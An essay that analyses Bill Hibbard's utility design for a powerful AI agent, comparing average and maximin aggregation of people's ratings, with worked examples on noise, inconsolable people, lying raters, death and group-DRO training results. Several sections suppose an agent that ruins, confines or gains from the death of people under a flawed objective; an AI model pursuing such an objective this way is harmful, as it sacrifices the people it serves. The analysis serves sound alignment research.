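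The agent also has no reason to prevent losses that leave the minimum unchanged, such as someone's fall from 0.9 to just above the lowest rating. It would still protect people on whom the least satisfied person depends, such as a doctor or a farmer. Hibbard also allows for altruistic ratings, so if the least satisfied person cares about others, their gains may raise his or her own rating. In both cases, though, other people matter to the agent only through their effect on the least satisfied person.

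Using the minimum also upsets the balance of influence that Hibbard wanted. He compares the limits of 0 and 1 on each person's rating to the democratic principle of one person, one vote, because nobody can add more than 1 to the sum. Someone who rates a future 0 instead of 0.6 lowers the average by only $0.6/n$, but brings the minimum down to 0 however the other 8 billion people rate it.

The agent's attention doesn't always stay on one person. Suppose four people start with ratings of 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.80. Each unit of the agent's effort raises one person's rating by 0.05, and the agent can divide a unit among several people.

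| Units spent in total | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Minimum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.475 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.575 |
| 28 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.800 |

The first two units go to person 1, who then catches up with person 2. The agent then has to raise both together, so each unit lifts the minimum by 0.025 instead of 0.05. Eight more units bring the pair level with person 3. The agent then divides each unit three ways, and it takes another 18 units to bring all three level with person 4, who has received nothing so far.

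If raising each person's utility takes the same effort, the agent that maximizes average utility has no reason to favor anyone, since every unit of effort adds 0.0125 to the average. If a unit did slightly more for person 4 than for the others, the agent would start with person 4.

Ties also create a problem for planning. When persons 1 and 2 are both at 0.30, helping only one of them leaves the minimum at 0.30. An agent that can help one person at a time and looks only one step ahead would see no value in helping either. Hibbard's agent looks further ahead and can see that helping both will raise the minimum. But if a million people are tied at the bottom, its plan has to extend far enough to help all of them before the minimum rises.

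### How errors choose the person to help

Hibbard gives two reasons for adding up everyone's ratings. The sum balances people's interests, and it filters out noise, because individuals value things inconsistently and their inconsistencies tend to cancel out over a large population. Taking the minimum instead amplifies the noise, because it favors ratings that errors have pushed down.

The size of the difference is easy to calculate, although Hibbard doesn't do so. Suppose the agent's estimate of each person's rating is the true rating plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The error in the average over $n$ people then has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. For 8 billion people, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 89,000, so if $\sigma$ is 0.05, the average is typically off by less than a millionth.

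For the minimum, let $\Phi(-t)$ be the chance that one error falls more than $t$ standard deviations below the mean. Among $n$ people, about $n\,\Phi(-t)$ will have an error that low. The lowest error should lie roughly where this number equals 1:

$$\Phi(-t) = \frac{1}{8 \times 10^{9}} = 1.25 \times 10^{-10}, \qquad t \approx 6.3.$$

The lowest of 8 billion errors lies a little over six standard deviations below the mean, or about 0.32 below it when $\sigma = 0.05$. If everyone's true rating is 0.60, the estimated average is still 0.60, but the estimated minimum is about 0.28. The agent would concentrate on someone who is no worse off than anybody else.

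Errors can also hide a person who is worse off. If one person's true rating is 0.40 and everyone else's is 0.60, the gap is four standard deviations of the error. Among 8 billion people, errors that large would push the measured ratings of about 250,000 others below 0.40. The agent would almost certainly serve only one of them instead.

Before taking the minimum, the agent averages over all the answers that each modelled person might give, which removes the noise from random changes of mind. Averaging doesn't correct a model that is consistently wrong about someone, perhaps because that person talks about life in an unusual way.

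The assumption of independent errors matters too. If the agent underestimates everyone by the same amount, it still identifies the least satisfied person, and its estimate of the minimum is no further off than its estimate of the average. Real errors are probably a mixture of independent and shared errors and needn't follow a normal distribution, so the figure of six standard deviations is only an illustration.

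A designer could reduce the problem by taking the minimum over groups, as Rawls did when he defined the least advantaged by income. If the agent first averaged the ratings within groups of a million people, each group's error would be a thousand times smaller than for one person, and the lowest of the 8,000 group errors would be only about 0.0002 below the mean. But one very unhappy person would hardly affect a group's average, and protecting such people is a large part of the reason to use a minimum.

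### Hibbard's objection and the best reply

Hibbard's main objection is political. He notes that mature democracies do more for people at the bottom, but that even the most progressive still help everyone else, so an agent that helped only the least contented might not be politically realistic. He adds that equation 7.14 has technical problems with people who are inconsolable or who die, and he adopts a compromise between the two equations.

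Hibbard's discussion of Rawls has drawn little published comment. In *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he says the design balances the values of individuals and could give some people more weight, for example to reward those who develop AI. Rawls doesn't come up. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) cite the book only in passing in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. *AGI Safety Literature Review* mentions a maximin proposal by Peter Vamplew and colleagues, but that proposal takes the minimum over utility functions or moral theories instead of over people.

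A defender of maximin could reply that Hibbard's objection concerns what people would accept, and people may be wrong. Hibbard himself doesn't think present attitudes should settle such questions. He asks whether we would want the prejudices of past centuries to run our world today, and points out that slavery persisted in the United States for most of a century under a democratic constitution.

The best reply, however, is that the agent's exclusive attention may not last. A government has a limited budget, so a policy of helping only the poorest would permanently leave everyone else without services. But a very capable agent might raise the lowest ratings quickly, and each time it did, it would have more people to help. In the four-person example, it is ready to help everyone after 28 units. Until then, the people above the minimum would have a kind of insurance, because the agent would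 help any of them who fell to the bottom.

A defender could also use Leben's argument in *Ethics for Robots*, which derives maximin for machines from the problem of getting self-interested individuals to cooperate. On this view, it matters whether the people who do worst under a rule still have a reason to accept it, and maximin gives them the strongest reason it can.

Hibbard's agent needs everyone's cooperation. It studies people closely enough to predict their judgments, and he suggests that they might consent to this intrusion in return for having their values represented in its choices. Maximizing the average gives each person a small, immediate influence, whereas under the minimum almost everyone gives up privacy for protection that applies only if they become the least satisfied person. Someone whose satisfaction falls from 0.9 to 0.3 gets no help as long as anyone is at 0.2.

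The reply also doesn't answer Arrow's objection, because an agent that will eventually help everyone would still accept heavy losses for many people in return for a tiny gain for the least satisfied person. The agent's attention can shift to other people only if the lowest rating can rise. In a population of 8 billion, there will always be people who are in severe pain or have just lost a child, and the agent may be able to do very little for them.

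## The person whom nothing can satisfy

Hibbard rejects the pure minimum partly because of people who are "inconsolably dissatisfied". He promises to explain the problem in his next section, but that section covers only people who die. The problem is that if such a person's rating never moves, the agent has nothing to maximise, and if it moves very slightly, the agent will give up almost everything else to move it.

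### A rating that never moves

Suppose person 1 rates every possible future 0.1. Call this constant rating $c$, and let $m(x)$ be the lowest rating that anyone else gives under policy $x$. Then

$$M(x) = \min\big(c,\; m(x)\big) = c \quad \text{whenever } m(x) \ge c.$$

In a group of 100 people, four possible futures might look like this:

| Future | Person 1 | Each of the other 99 | Average | Minimum |
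|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent helps everyone it can | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.892 | 0.10 |
| It does little | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.496 | 0.10 |
| It ruins the other 99 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.10 |
| It ruins them further | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.051 | 0.05 |

The top three futures have the same minimum, so an agent that maximises the minimum has no reason to prefer a world where 99 people thrive to one where it has ruined them all. It has a reason to avoid only the last future, in which the others fall below 0.10. Because the agent averages the minimum over possible futures, a plan with an even chance of ruining the other 99 still scores 0.10, the same as a safe plan. If person 1 rated everything 0, the bottom of the scale, all the futures would tie, including the last, and the agent would have no reason to prefer any of them.

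An agent with a flat objective may still act. Hibbard's agent takes an action with the highest score, and when every action ties, any of them qualifies. A real system might miss the tie, because Hibbard suggests approximating his equations by sampling possible futures, which would give each action a slightly wrong score. The agent would then pick the action with the largest upward error in person 1's estimated rating. The action's effects on the other 99 people wouldn't matter as long as their ratings stayed above 0.10.

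If one person in a billion is inconsolable, a population of 8 billion should contain about eight such people. The chance that it contains none is roughly $e^{-8}$, or one in 3,000.

Under the average rule, person 1 causes no trouble:

$$A(x) = \frac{0.1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=2}^{n} u_i(x).$$

The first term is the same for every policy, so it cancels when the agent compares policies. Hibbard relies on this when he defends his use of people's own ratings. He says that someone who gives every future the same low or high value has no effect on the agent's choices. This is true when the agent uses his average. When it uses his minimum, a uniformly high rating still has no effect, because someone else's is lower, but a uniformly low rating is always the minimum, so no one else's ratings affect the agent's choices.

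The average rule doesn't protect person 1, though. If person 1's rating stays at 0.1 whatever happens, the agent could take away person 1's home and its score wouldn't fall unless other people minded. The minimum rule has the same gap, because both rules measure harm to a person only through that person's rating.

### A hundredth for one person

Ratings that never change at all are probably rare. It is easier to imagine someone whom the agent can help a tiny bit at an enormous price. Let $s$ be the share of the world's resources that the agent diverts to person 1, and suppose that

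$$u_1 = 0.10 + 0.01s, \qquad u_i = 0.90 - 0.78s \quad \text{for everyone else}.$$

With nothing diverted, person 1 is at 0.10 and the others are at 0.90. With everything diverted, person 1 reaches 0.11 and the others drop to 0.12. Person 1 is the lowest at every point in between, so the minimum keeps rising as more is diverted, and the agent diverts everything. In the group of 100, the average falls from 0.892 to about 0.120. The other 99 people lose a total of 77.22 so that person 1 gains 0.01, which is more than 7,700 units lost for each unit gained.

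This is the same bargain as in Arrow's costly treatment, but person 1 doesn't have to be ill. A low rating is enough.

Tolerance for waste is part of what defines the rule, so a designer can't treat this as a fault in one implementation. Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, starts with a family of rules that add up utilities, giving more weight to people lower in the ranking. To get from that family to the minimum, he adds a condition about transfers that take a small amount $\alpha$ from a better-off person and deliver only $\gamma\alpha$ to a worse-off one. The condition requires that, for every efficiency $\gamma$ above zero, some such transfer is an improvement. In the example $\gamma$ is about 0.00013, and the condition would allow it to be a million times smaller. Strictly, leximin fits the condition better than the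 minimum does, because helping someone who is not at the bottom leaves the minimum unchanged.

One remedy is Roberts's weighted mixture of the average and the minimum. If person 1's rating is constant, the minimum's part of the mixture is constant too, so only the average affects the agent's choice. In the costly case, the minimum rises by 0.01 while the average falls by about 0.772, so the agent diverts everything only if the minimum has more than 98.7 per cent of the weight. The designer still has to choose the weight, and the problem provides no basis for choosing it.

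### Two repairs that keep the minimum

Leximin seems the natural repair for someone who wants to keep absolute priority for the worst-off. It works when person 1's rating is 0.10 under every policy. All policies then tie on the lowest rating, so leximin compares them on the second-lowest, and the agent goes back to helping other people.

But leximin considers the other ratings only when the lowest ratings are exactly tied. As in the three-policy example, a difference of 0.0001 in the lowest rating decides the choice. For the same reason, leximin still chooses to raise the lowest rating from 0.10 to 0.11, however much others lose.

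Leximin is also awkward to implement, because it compares whole lists of ratings and Hibbard's agent needs one number for each future. If people rated futures to two decimal places, a programmer could sort the ratings from lowest to highest and treat them as the digits of one number in base 101. A larger number would then mean a better future under leximin, but for 8 billion people each number would have 8 billion digits.

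The other repair changes the scale. In 1975 the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a solution to bargaining problems in which each side gets the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. Adapted to the agent, the idea is to measure each rating against the range that the agent can achieve for that person:

$$v_i(x) = \frac{u_i(x) - l_i}{h_i - l_i},$$

where $l_i$ and $h_i$ are the lowest and highest ratings the agent could bring about for person $i$. The agent then maximises the lowest $v_i$.

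In the case where raising person 1's rating lowers everyone else's, person 1's rating ranges from 0.10 to 0.11 and the others' from 0.12 to 0.90. The rescaled ratings are $s$ for person 1 and $1-s$ for the others, so the minimum is highest at $s = 0.5$. This puts person 1 at 0.105 and the others at 0.51. The others do better than the 0.12 they would get without rescaling, but each still gives up 0.39 so that person 1 can gain 0.005.

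Rescaling divides by the range, so a tiny range magnifies tiny differences. If the agent could raise person 1's rating only from 0.1000 to 0.1001, the rescaled ratings would still be $s$ and $1-s$, and the agent would still divert half the world's resources. If a person's rating is constant, the range is zero and the formula is undefined. A designer could fix the flat objective by making an exception and dropping that person from the minimum. However, estimates of a constant rating would still vary slightly through sampling error. If the agent mistook this variation for a range, it would spend half the world's resources trying to raise a rating it cannot change.

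The outcome also depends heavily on where the range starts. Kalai and Smorodinsky measured gains from what each side gets if the bargaining fails. If the agent did the same, with the present ratings as the starting point, it could not lower the other 99 people's ratings from 0.90. That baseline solves the problem of the inconsolable person by ruling out redistribution, so the agent also could not take anything from anyone to help a person who was starving.

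### Pretending to be miserable

So far person 1 has been honest, but the minimum rule also rewards dishonesty. A person can gain by rating every future low except the one they want. Rating all futures equally low gains them nothing, because the objective is then the same for every future.

Suppose three people face two futures, F and G. Person 1 honestly rates F at 0.5 and G at 0.6, while the other two rate F at 0.9 and G at 0.05. The minimum is 0.5 for F and 0.05 for G, so a maximin agent picks F. If person 1 claims to rate F at 0 and G at 1, the minimums become 0 and 0.05, and the agent picks G. One person's slight preference has then overridden two strong ones. Under the average rule, the same lie lowers F's score from 0.77 to 0.60 and raises G's from 0.23 to 0.37, so the agent still picks F. One person's exaggeration can change the choice under this rule only when the average scores are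 close.

Other people would presumably learn the trick. If two people each rate every future 0 except their own favourite, and their favourites differ, the lowest rating is 0 in every future and the objective again ranks them all equally. Leximin is worse here, because it ranks a future that one liar likes above a future that neither likes, however much the honest people prefer the second. The first future has one fewer zero.

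Questioning a model of each person doesn't protect Hibbard's agent from this, because an accurate model of someone who would lie gives the same false answer. To avoid this, the agent would have to read people's values from the model without asking it, and Hibbard says we don't know how to do that. Judging satisfaction from behaviour instead would bring back the outside judges he wanted to keep out.

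### Who should pay for expensive tastes

Someone may also be sincerely dissatisfied for a reason that gives them little claim on others. In *What Is Equality?*, a pair of essays from 1981, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a man, Louis, who deliberately cultivates a taste for luxuries. A society that tried to make everyone equally satisfied would have to give Louis more than others. Dworkin thought this unfair and argued that Louis should have an equal share of resources and pay for his tastes out of it. He made an exception for cravings that a person wishes to be rid of, which he treated more like a handicap. G. A. Cohen replied that compensation should depend on whether people could have avoided their expensive tastes, since many never chose them.

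The agent gives a rating of 0.1 the same priority whether it comes from chronic pain, a cultivated taste or a successful lie.

Hibbard's design allows a version of Dworkin's test. The agent could ask the modelled person to rate a future in which the craving has gone. Someone who wants to be free of it would rate that future highly, so if the agent could bring it about, that person would not be inconsolable. Someone who values the taste would give that future a low rating, and Dworkin would say this person has no claim to extra resources.

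The test fails for some of the people the agent most needs to understand. Severe depression can make every future look worthless, including one of full recovery. A depressed person might rate recovery 0.1 today and be glad of it a year later. To keep the agent from altering people, Hibbard has it use their present ratings. It would therefore count this treatable person as inconsolable, and see no point in treatment, until it relearned their values.

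### Training for the worst group of data

Researchers in machine learning have run into a similar problem with groups of data. They measure a model's error by its loss, a number that rises as predictions get worse. Standard training minimises the average loss over all examples. In group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, the objective is the average loss of whichever group currently does worst:

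$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; L_g(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and $L_g$ for the loss of group $g$. Since low loss is good, this is the minimum rule with the sign reversed.

The algorithm in common use comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. It keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and repeats these steps:

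1. Take a training example and compute its loss under the current model.
2. Multiply the weight of the example's group by $e^{\eta \times \text{loss}}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

A group with a high loss gains weight, and the model learns more from its examples. When the loss falls, the weight can move to other groups.

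Sagawa and colleagues tested this on groups that were rare but learnable. In one dataset, the model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds in 4,795 photographs. Most waterbirds appeared against water, and only 56 photographs showed one on land. Standard training, even with its settings tuned for the worst group, got 97.0 per cent right on average but only 63.7 per cent in the worst group. Group DRO got 93.5 per cent on average and 91.4 per cent in the worst group. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, group DRO raised accuracy in the worst group from 66.4 to 77.7 per cent and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points.

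The gains depended on stopping the networks from fitting their training data perfectly. A network that has memorised every training example has almost no loss in any group, so neither the average nor the worst-group objective can improve much further. With ordinary settings on a dataset of celebrity faces, both methods reached only 41.1 per cent accuracy in the worst group. The objective is flat here too, but because the training loss has almost vanished in every group.

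Now suppose that one group's loss cannot fall. Two groups start with equal weight, their losses stay at 1.0 and 0.6, and $\eta$ is 0.1. After 100 updates of each weight, the ratio between them is $e^{4}$, or about 55 to 1. The group with the higher loss now has 98 per cent of the weight, even though training cannot reduce its loss. Training therefore puts little weight on reducing the other group's loss, even if that loss could fall from 0.6 to 0.2.

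### Counting only the loss that training can remove

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues described this failure in language models in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019), shortly before the group DRO algorithm appeared. Some kinds of text are harder to predict than others, however good the model is. Newspaper stories, for example, vary more than restaurant reviews. A training method that compares raw losses will concentrate on newspaper stories even when the model can't get any better at predicting them.

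Their remedy was to subtract a baseline. For each topic, they fitted a simple model that predicts a word from the word before it, and they used its loss as an estimate of how hard the topic is. The objective then becomes the excess loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \big[L_g(\theta) - L_g^{\text{ref}}\big].$$

The baseline can be inaccurate without changing the comparison between topics, as long as the error is the same for every topic.

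Oren and colleagues trained models on mixtures of Yelp restaurant reviews and newswire sentences, then tested them on reviews alone. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. A model trained only on reviews had a perplexity of 32. When reviews made up 10 per cent of the training text, ordinary training gave 43. Their method, which trains on the worst-performing share of topics instead of just the worst one, lowered this by 5.5 points. Without the baseline, training focused almost entirely on news, and the model did worse on reviews as the share of news grew.

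Another comparison in the paper is closer to the case of one inconsolable person. When they removed the topics and let the method concentrate on any set of badly predicted sentences, perplexity rose above 80. The worst sentences were often garbled text that no model should learn to produce. A worst case chosen from individual sentences is much more likely to be an oddity than one chosen from large groups.

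In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) used excess loss to decide how much of each kind of text to include in a language model's training data. They trained a reference model with 280 million parameters, then trained another model of the same size with group DRO on the excess loss. They kept only the average weight for each kind of text from this second run, and used these weights to mix the training data for a model with 8 billion parameters.

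The large model, trained on a collection of 22 kinds of text, scored 6.5 percentage points higher than a model trained on the default mixture, averaged across five question-answering and word-prediction tasks. It reached the default model's accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. The share of general web text rose from 11 to 61 per cent and the share of scientific preprints fell from 10.5 to 0.4 per cent, yet the model predicted all 22 kinds better. Xie and colleagues did not get the same gains when they used raw loss alone, which gives more weight to the hardest text.

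The method was less reliable at a larger scale. The billion-parameter model trained directly by group DRO did worse than the ordinary one on all 22 kinds of text, although the weights it produced for them were still useful. The paper also warns that if the data is divided very finely, group DRO may put all its weight on a few worst-case examples.

Later theoretical work treats the adjustment as routine. *Robust Learning in Heterogeneous Contexts* (2021) counts only the part of the risk that a model's parameters can reduce and regards the raw worst case as too conservative. *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2024) gives artificial groups different amounts of noise and measures each against its own lowest achievable loss.

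### A test on groups of patients

Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, group patients by which medical tests they have had. They prove that if two groups come from the same population and one has had extra tests, that group's lowest achievable loss is no higher than the other's. A group can therefore have a high loss simply because its doctors ordered fewer tests.

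The first experiments used artificial data, for which the lowest achievable loss could be calculated. The largest of four groups had 4,000 patients and very noisy tests, so no model could get the group's loss much below 1.01, compared with 1.10 for guessing. The smallest had 100 patients and accurate tests, and its loss could in principle fall to 0.15. Group DRO on raw loss prioritized the largest group, which had little room to improve. It left that group only 0.02 above its best possible loss and the smallest 0.51 above. Training on excess loss reduced the smallest group's gap from 0.51 to 0.39. These are averages over six runs that varied a good deal, but in another design, where the groups shared no tests, the worst gap fell from 0.27 to 0.12.

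When Konti and colleagues made the smallest group much rarer, with 30 patients compared with 20,000 in the largest, the two objectives did about equally well. The neglected group then also had the highest raw loss, so both methods gave it priority.

The advantage mostly disappeared on real patients. In a survey of 17,005 American adults, the groups had similar achievable losses, and the worst group's excess loss was 0.264 with the adjustment and 0.275 without it. Among 920 heart patients from four hospitals, the adjustment raised the worst group's excess loss from 0.197 to 0.276, probably because the researchers had to estimate each hospital's achievable loss from few patients. For the smallest hospital, with 123 patients, they estimated 0.238 but lowered the figure to 0.076 to allow for uncertainty, which made the model appear to have far more room to improve there than it probably did.

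Even that result is hard to interpret. The researchers calculated the excess losses from the same doubtful estimates, and the adjusted method had a lower raw loss in the worst hospital, 0.558 against 0.589. They report no significance tests for these comparisons. The experiments do support the claim that subtracting a baseline helps when groups differ in how much they can improve and the designer can measure the difference.

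An error in the other direction could do more harm. If a reference model has seen little text in some dialect, it will predict that dialect badly, and its high loss will make the dialect look hard. Excess loss would then steer training away from a group that earlier training had already neglected.

### Groups of data are not people

A group of data has no welfare. News stories don't suffer when a model predicts them badly, and giving up on the part of their loss that cannot fall doesn't wrong them. Even in the medical study, the loss measures errors in predicting a patient's disease or a feature of a scan, not how well the patient's life is going. A group also can't exaggerate its loss to attract attention. Results about groups can show how a minimum behaves as a training objective, but not what an agent owes someone it can't satisfy. That question becomes more pressing when the groups consist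 of people with different preferences, as in MaxMin-RLHF, a method for training language models.

A designer could still use the subtraction. A person's shortfall would be the gap between their rating and the highest rating the agent could achieve for them, and the agent would make the largest shortfall as small as possible. A person with a constant rating always has a shortfall of zero, so they don't affect the agent's choice and the rule needs no special exception for them. In the costly case, the shortfalls are $0.01(1-s)$ for person 1 and $0.78s$ for the others. They are equal at $s = 1/79$, where person 1's rating is 0.1001 and the others' ratings are 0.890. The agent diverts a little over 1 per cent of the world's resources, compared with 50 per cent under rescaling and 100 per cent under the plain minimum.

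This handles both of person 1's problems better than leximin or rescaling. But it requires comparing units of utility across people, so a designer who chose maximin because only utility levels seemed comparable can't use it.

More seriously, the agent would no longer give priority to the worst-off. Someone at 0.85 who could reach 0.95 has a shortfall of 0.10, while someone at 0.10 who could reach only 0.15 has a shortfall of 0.05. The agent would help the person at 0.85 first. Anyone who chose the minimum rule to protect people in misery would want the agent to start with the person at 0.10.

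## The person who dies

An inconsolable person gives every future the same low rating, but a dead person gives none, so the designer has to choose a number for them or leave them out. Hibbard goes through these options when he explains why he rejects the minimum. With all but one, either the agent can no longer raise its score or it may gain from the death of the least satisfied person. The remaining option changes the agent's objective partway through.

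### What score should a dead person get?

Suppose person 1 rates the future 0.2 while alive, and persons 2 and 3 rate it 0.8. The table shows the minimum in three possible futures under different treatments of person 1's death. In the last column, persons 2 and 3 also do worse, perhaps because the agent neglects them or because the death horrifies them.

| Treatment of person 1's death | Person 1 lives, others at 0.8 | Person 1 dies, others at 0.8 | Person 1 dies, others at 0.3 |
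|---|---|---|---|
| Score it 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the last value, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Score it above the last value, at 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Drop person 1 from the calculation | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

If death scores 0, the agent has a strong reason to keep person 1 alive. But if it can't prevent the death, the minimum is 0 however well the others do, so the objective gives the agent no reason to help them. A concave rule based on the logarithm also fails here, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity.

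If person 1 keeps their last value after dying, the minimum stays at 0.2 and the agent again has no reason to help the others. It also has no reason to prevent the death. It may even gain from an early death, although Hibbard doesn't mention this. If an illness would soon lower person 1's rating to 0.1, a death today would hold it at 0.2.

Dropping person 1 raises the minimum from 0.2 to 0.8. Person 1 would presumably give a very low rating to a future in which the agent kills them, but that rating no longer counts. Even if the others are so horrified that their ratings fall to 0.3, the minimum is still higher than when all three were alive. Giving the dead a score of 0.5 creates the same incentive.

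No number in between solves the problem. Let $v$ be the score for person 1's death, $u_1$ the rating person 1 gives while alive, and $m$ the lowest rating among the others, with $m > u_1$. After the death, the minimum is

$$\min(v, m).$$

If $v$ is no higher than $u_1$, the minimum after the death equals $v$ for every $m$ above $u_1$, so the agent has no reason to improve the others' lives. If $v$ is higher than $u_1$, the death raises the minimum, so the agent gains from it.

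### Removing people only after they have died

Hibbard's remaining option is to keep person 1 in the calculation while the agent plans and remove them only after they have died. If the agent scores a predicted death at 0, it has no reason to cause one, because the death would lower the predicted minimum from 0.2 to 0. If person 1 does die, the agent can then go back to helping persons 2 and 3.

He objects that the removal would be inconsistent with choosing actions to maximise expected utility. The agent picks each action for its effect on the current objective, but the designers have built in the removal, which changes that objective.

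Suppose person 1 will die on Friday whatever the agent does, and a flood on Saturday will lower everyone else's utility from 0.8 to 0.3 unless the agent builds a wall on Thursday. On Thursday, the agent still counts person 1, whose utility on Saturday will be 0. Saturday's minimum is therefore 0 with or without the wall, so the agent has no reason to build it. By Saturday, the agent no longer counts person 1, and the minimum is 0.3 when it could have been 0.8. The agent predicted everything correctly but still failed to prevent a large loss under its new objective.

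The designer could let the agent anticipate the removal and judge Saturday's outcomes by the objective that will apply that day. The agent would then build the wall. But in a case where it could keep person 1 alive, it would also calculate that person 1's death raises Saturday's minimum from 0.2 to 0.8, so it would again have an incentive to kill them.

I don't think the inconsistency alone rules this option out. Hibbard accepts the same kind of inconsistency when he has the agent relearn people's values, because he thinks the alternative is worse. A designer could defend removing the dead in the same way.

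### Why Hibbard fixes the set of people at the present

Hibbard's agent counts only the people alive when it makes its calculation, so it can't raise its score by creating people who are easy to please or by replacing existing people. If it counted the future population instead, replacing person 1 with a newcomer whose rating is 1 would raise the average from 0.6 to 0.87 and the minimum from 0.2 to 0.8. With a fixed set, the newcomer doesn't count and the agent still has to give person 1 a score.

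The drawback is that people born later have no direct influence. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023, since updated) reports 132 million births in 2025. An agent that fixed its set at the start of that year would have considered these children only as far as the people in the set cared about them. Hibbard's equations never update the set, so adding newcomers would require another mechanism, such as the consensus of existing members that he suggests.

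### Dead now or dead in the future

Hibbard's wording leaves some doubt about which deaths score 0. People judge a future from a particular moment, which his agent sets to the present. He gives 0 to anyone who is dead at that moment, but doesn't expressly give it to someone who is alive then and dead in the future they judge.

Taken literally, the zero applies only to people who have already died. The agent uses present-day ratings, so anyone alive today can rate a future that includes their own death. A woman of 80 might rate the world 50 years from now at 0.7 if her grandchildren are thriving and at 0.1 if they are starving. Her rating still depends on what the agent does, so her eventual death doesn't make the objective flat.

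On this reading, her own low rating of a future in which the agent kills her discourages the agent from doing so. Someone in despair may lack that protection. If a person rates every future in which they live at 0.1 and a future without them at 0.3, and theirs is the lowest rating, the agent raises the minimum by killing them. It would do so even if their despair were treatable.

The literal reading causes a different problem once somebody in the set has died. Unless someone removes them from the set, they contribute a 0 to every future from the agent's next update onwards, so the minimum is 0 whatever the agent does. The average avoids this problem because a constant rating cancels out when the agent compares actions.

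Hibbard's account of the dilemma fits a broader reading better. He writes about a person the model predicts will die, and about that person's last value while alive, which suggests he also means deaths in the future being considered. If those deaths score 0, the minimum is 0 in any future where someone in the set has died.

The broader reading also undermines the average, though more slowly. Everyone alive today will almost certainly be dead in 150 years. If the set never changes and the dead score 0, every future that far ahead has an average of 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. This conflicts with Hibbard's wish to weight long-term consequences heavily.

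### Half a second

Ritchie and Mathieu put the number of deaths in 2025 at 63 million, using United Nations data. A year has 31,536,000 seconds, so the average time between deaths is

$$\frac{31{,}536{,}000}{63{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.50 \text{ seconds}.$$

The rate has hardly changed since. *All countries*, a table from INED, the French institute for demographic studies, gives the United Nations projection for 2026 as 7.7 deaths per 1,000 people in a population of 8.30 billion. That is about 64 million deaths.

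If the agent's set contains everyone alive now and future deaths score 0, the minimum will reach 0 after about half a second and stay there. The chance that nobody dies is about $e^{-2}$, or 0.14, over the next second and about one in 500 million over the next ten seconds.

Only the moments before the next death could then contribute to the agent's total over time, so it would in effect plan only half a second ahead. Removing people from the calculation after they die would let the agent make a new plan after each death, but each plan would still end at the next death.

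A much smaller population doesn't avoid the problem. Take 1,000 people who each have a 0.75 per cent chance of dying within a year, close to the world rate, and assume that their deaths are independent. The chance that all of them survive the year is

$$(1-0.0075)^{1000} \approx 0.0005.$$

If each living person's rating is 0.5, the minimum at the end of the year is 0.5 when everyone survives and 0 otherwise. The expected minimum is about 0.00027.

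An agent can still maximise such a small number, with terrible results. Suppose it could cut everyone's yearly risk of death from 0.75 to 0.5 per cent by confining them to safe rooms, where their ratings would fall from 0.5 to 0.1. The chance that everyone survives the year would rise to about 0.0067, and the expected minimum would more than double, to 0.00067. The agent would therefore confine all 1,000 people, even though this would save only two or three lives a year on average.

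### Averaging over futures before taking the minimum

Reversing the order of the calculation avoids this result. Instead of finding the lowest rating in each future and then averaging, the agent can work out each person's expected rating and then take the lowest. If everyone alive has a rating of $u$ and faces the same independent risk of death $p$, the two calculations give

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_i u_i\big] = u(1-p)^n, \qquad \min_i \mathbb{E}[u_i] = u(1-p).$$

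The population size $n$ affects the expected minimum but not the lowest expected rating. For the 1,000 people, the lowest expected rating is 0.496 if they stay free and just under 0.10 if the agent confines them, so the agent leaves them free. Leben's rule for car crashes likewise compares each person's chance of survival, so one possible death doesn't reduce the value of every option to 0.

This change weakens the protection the minimum is supposed to give. Suppose the agent could raise 999 people's ratings from 0.50 to 0.51 by killing one person chosen at random. Leaving other risks aside, each person's expected rating would rise to $0.999 \times 0.51$, or about 0.509, so the agent would go ahead. The expected minimum would fall from 0.50 to 0, so an agent that maximised it would refuse.

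The change also doesn't help when a death is certain. A patient who will die tonight whatever the agent does has an expected rating of 0 for tomorrow. The lowest expected rating for tomorrow is then 0, and no plan can raise it. Among 8.3 billion people, someone will always be in that position.

### The average and the incentive to kill

The average also depends on how the designer treats death. If the set of people is fixed and a dead person is rated 0, losing person 1 changes the ratings from (0.2, 0.8, 0.8) to (0, 0.8, 0.8), and the average falls from 0.60 to 0.53. Losing person 2 instead would lower it to 0.33. The agent has no direct reason to kill either of them, but it values the unhappy person's life much less.

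Person 1's death would therefore lower the average less than anyone else's would. If it freed enough resources to raise persons 2 and 3 from 0.80 to 0.95, the average would be 0.63 and the agent would accept the death. In a population of billions, the agent would accept it for a tiny gain to each other person, as long as those gains totaled more than 0.2.

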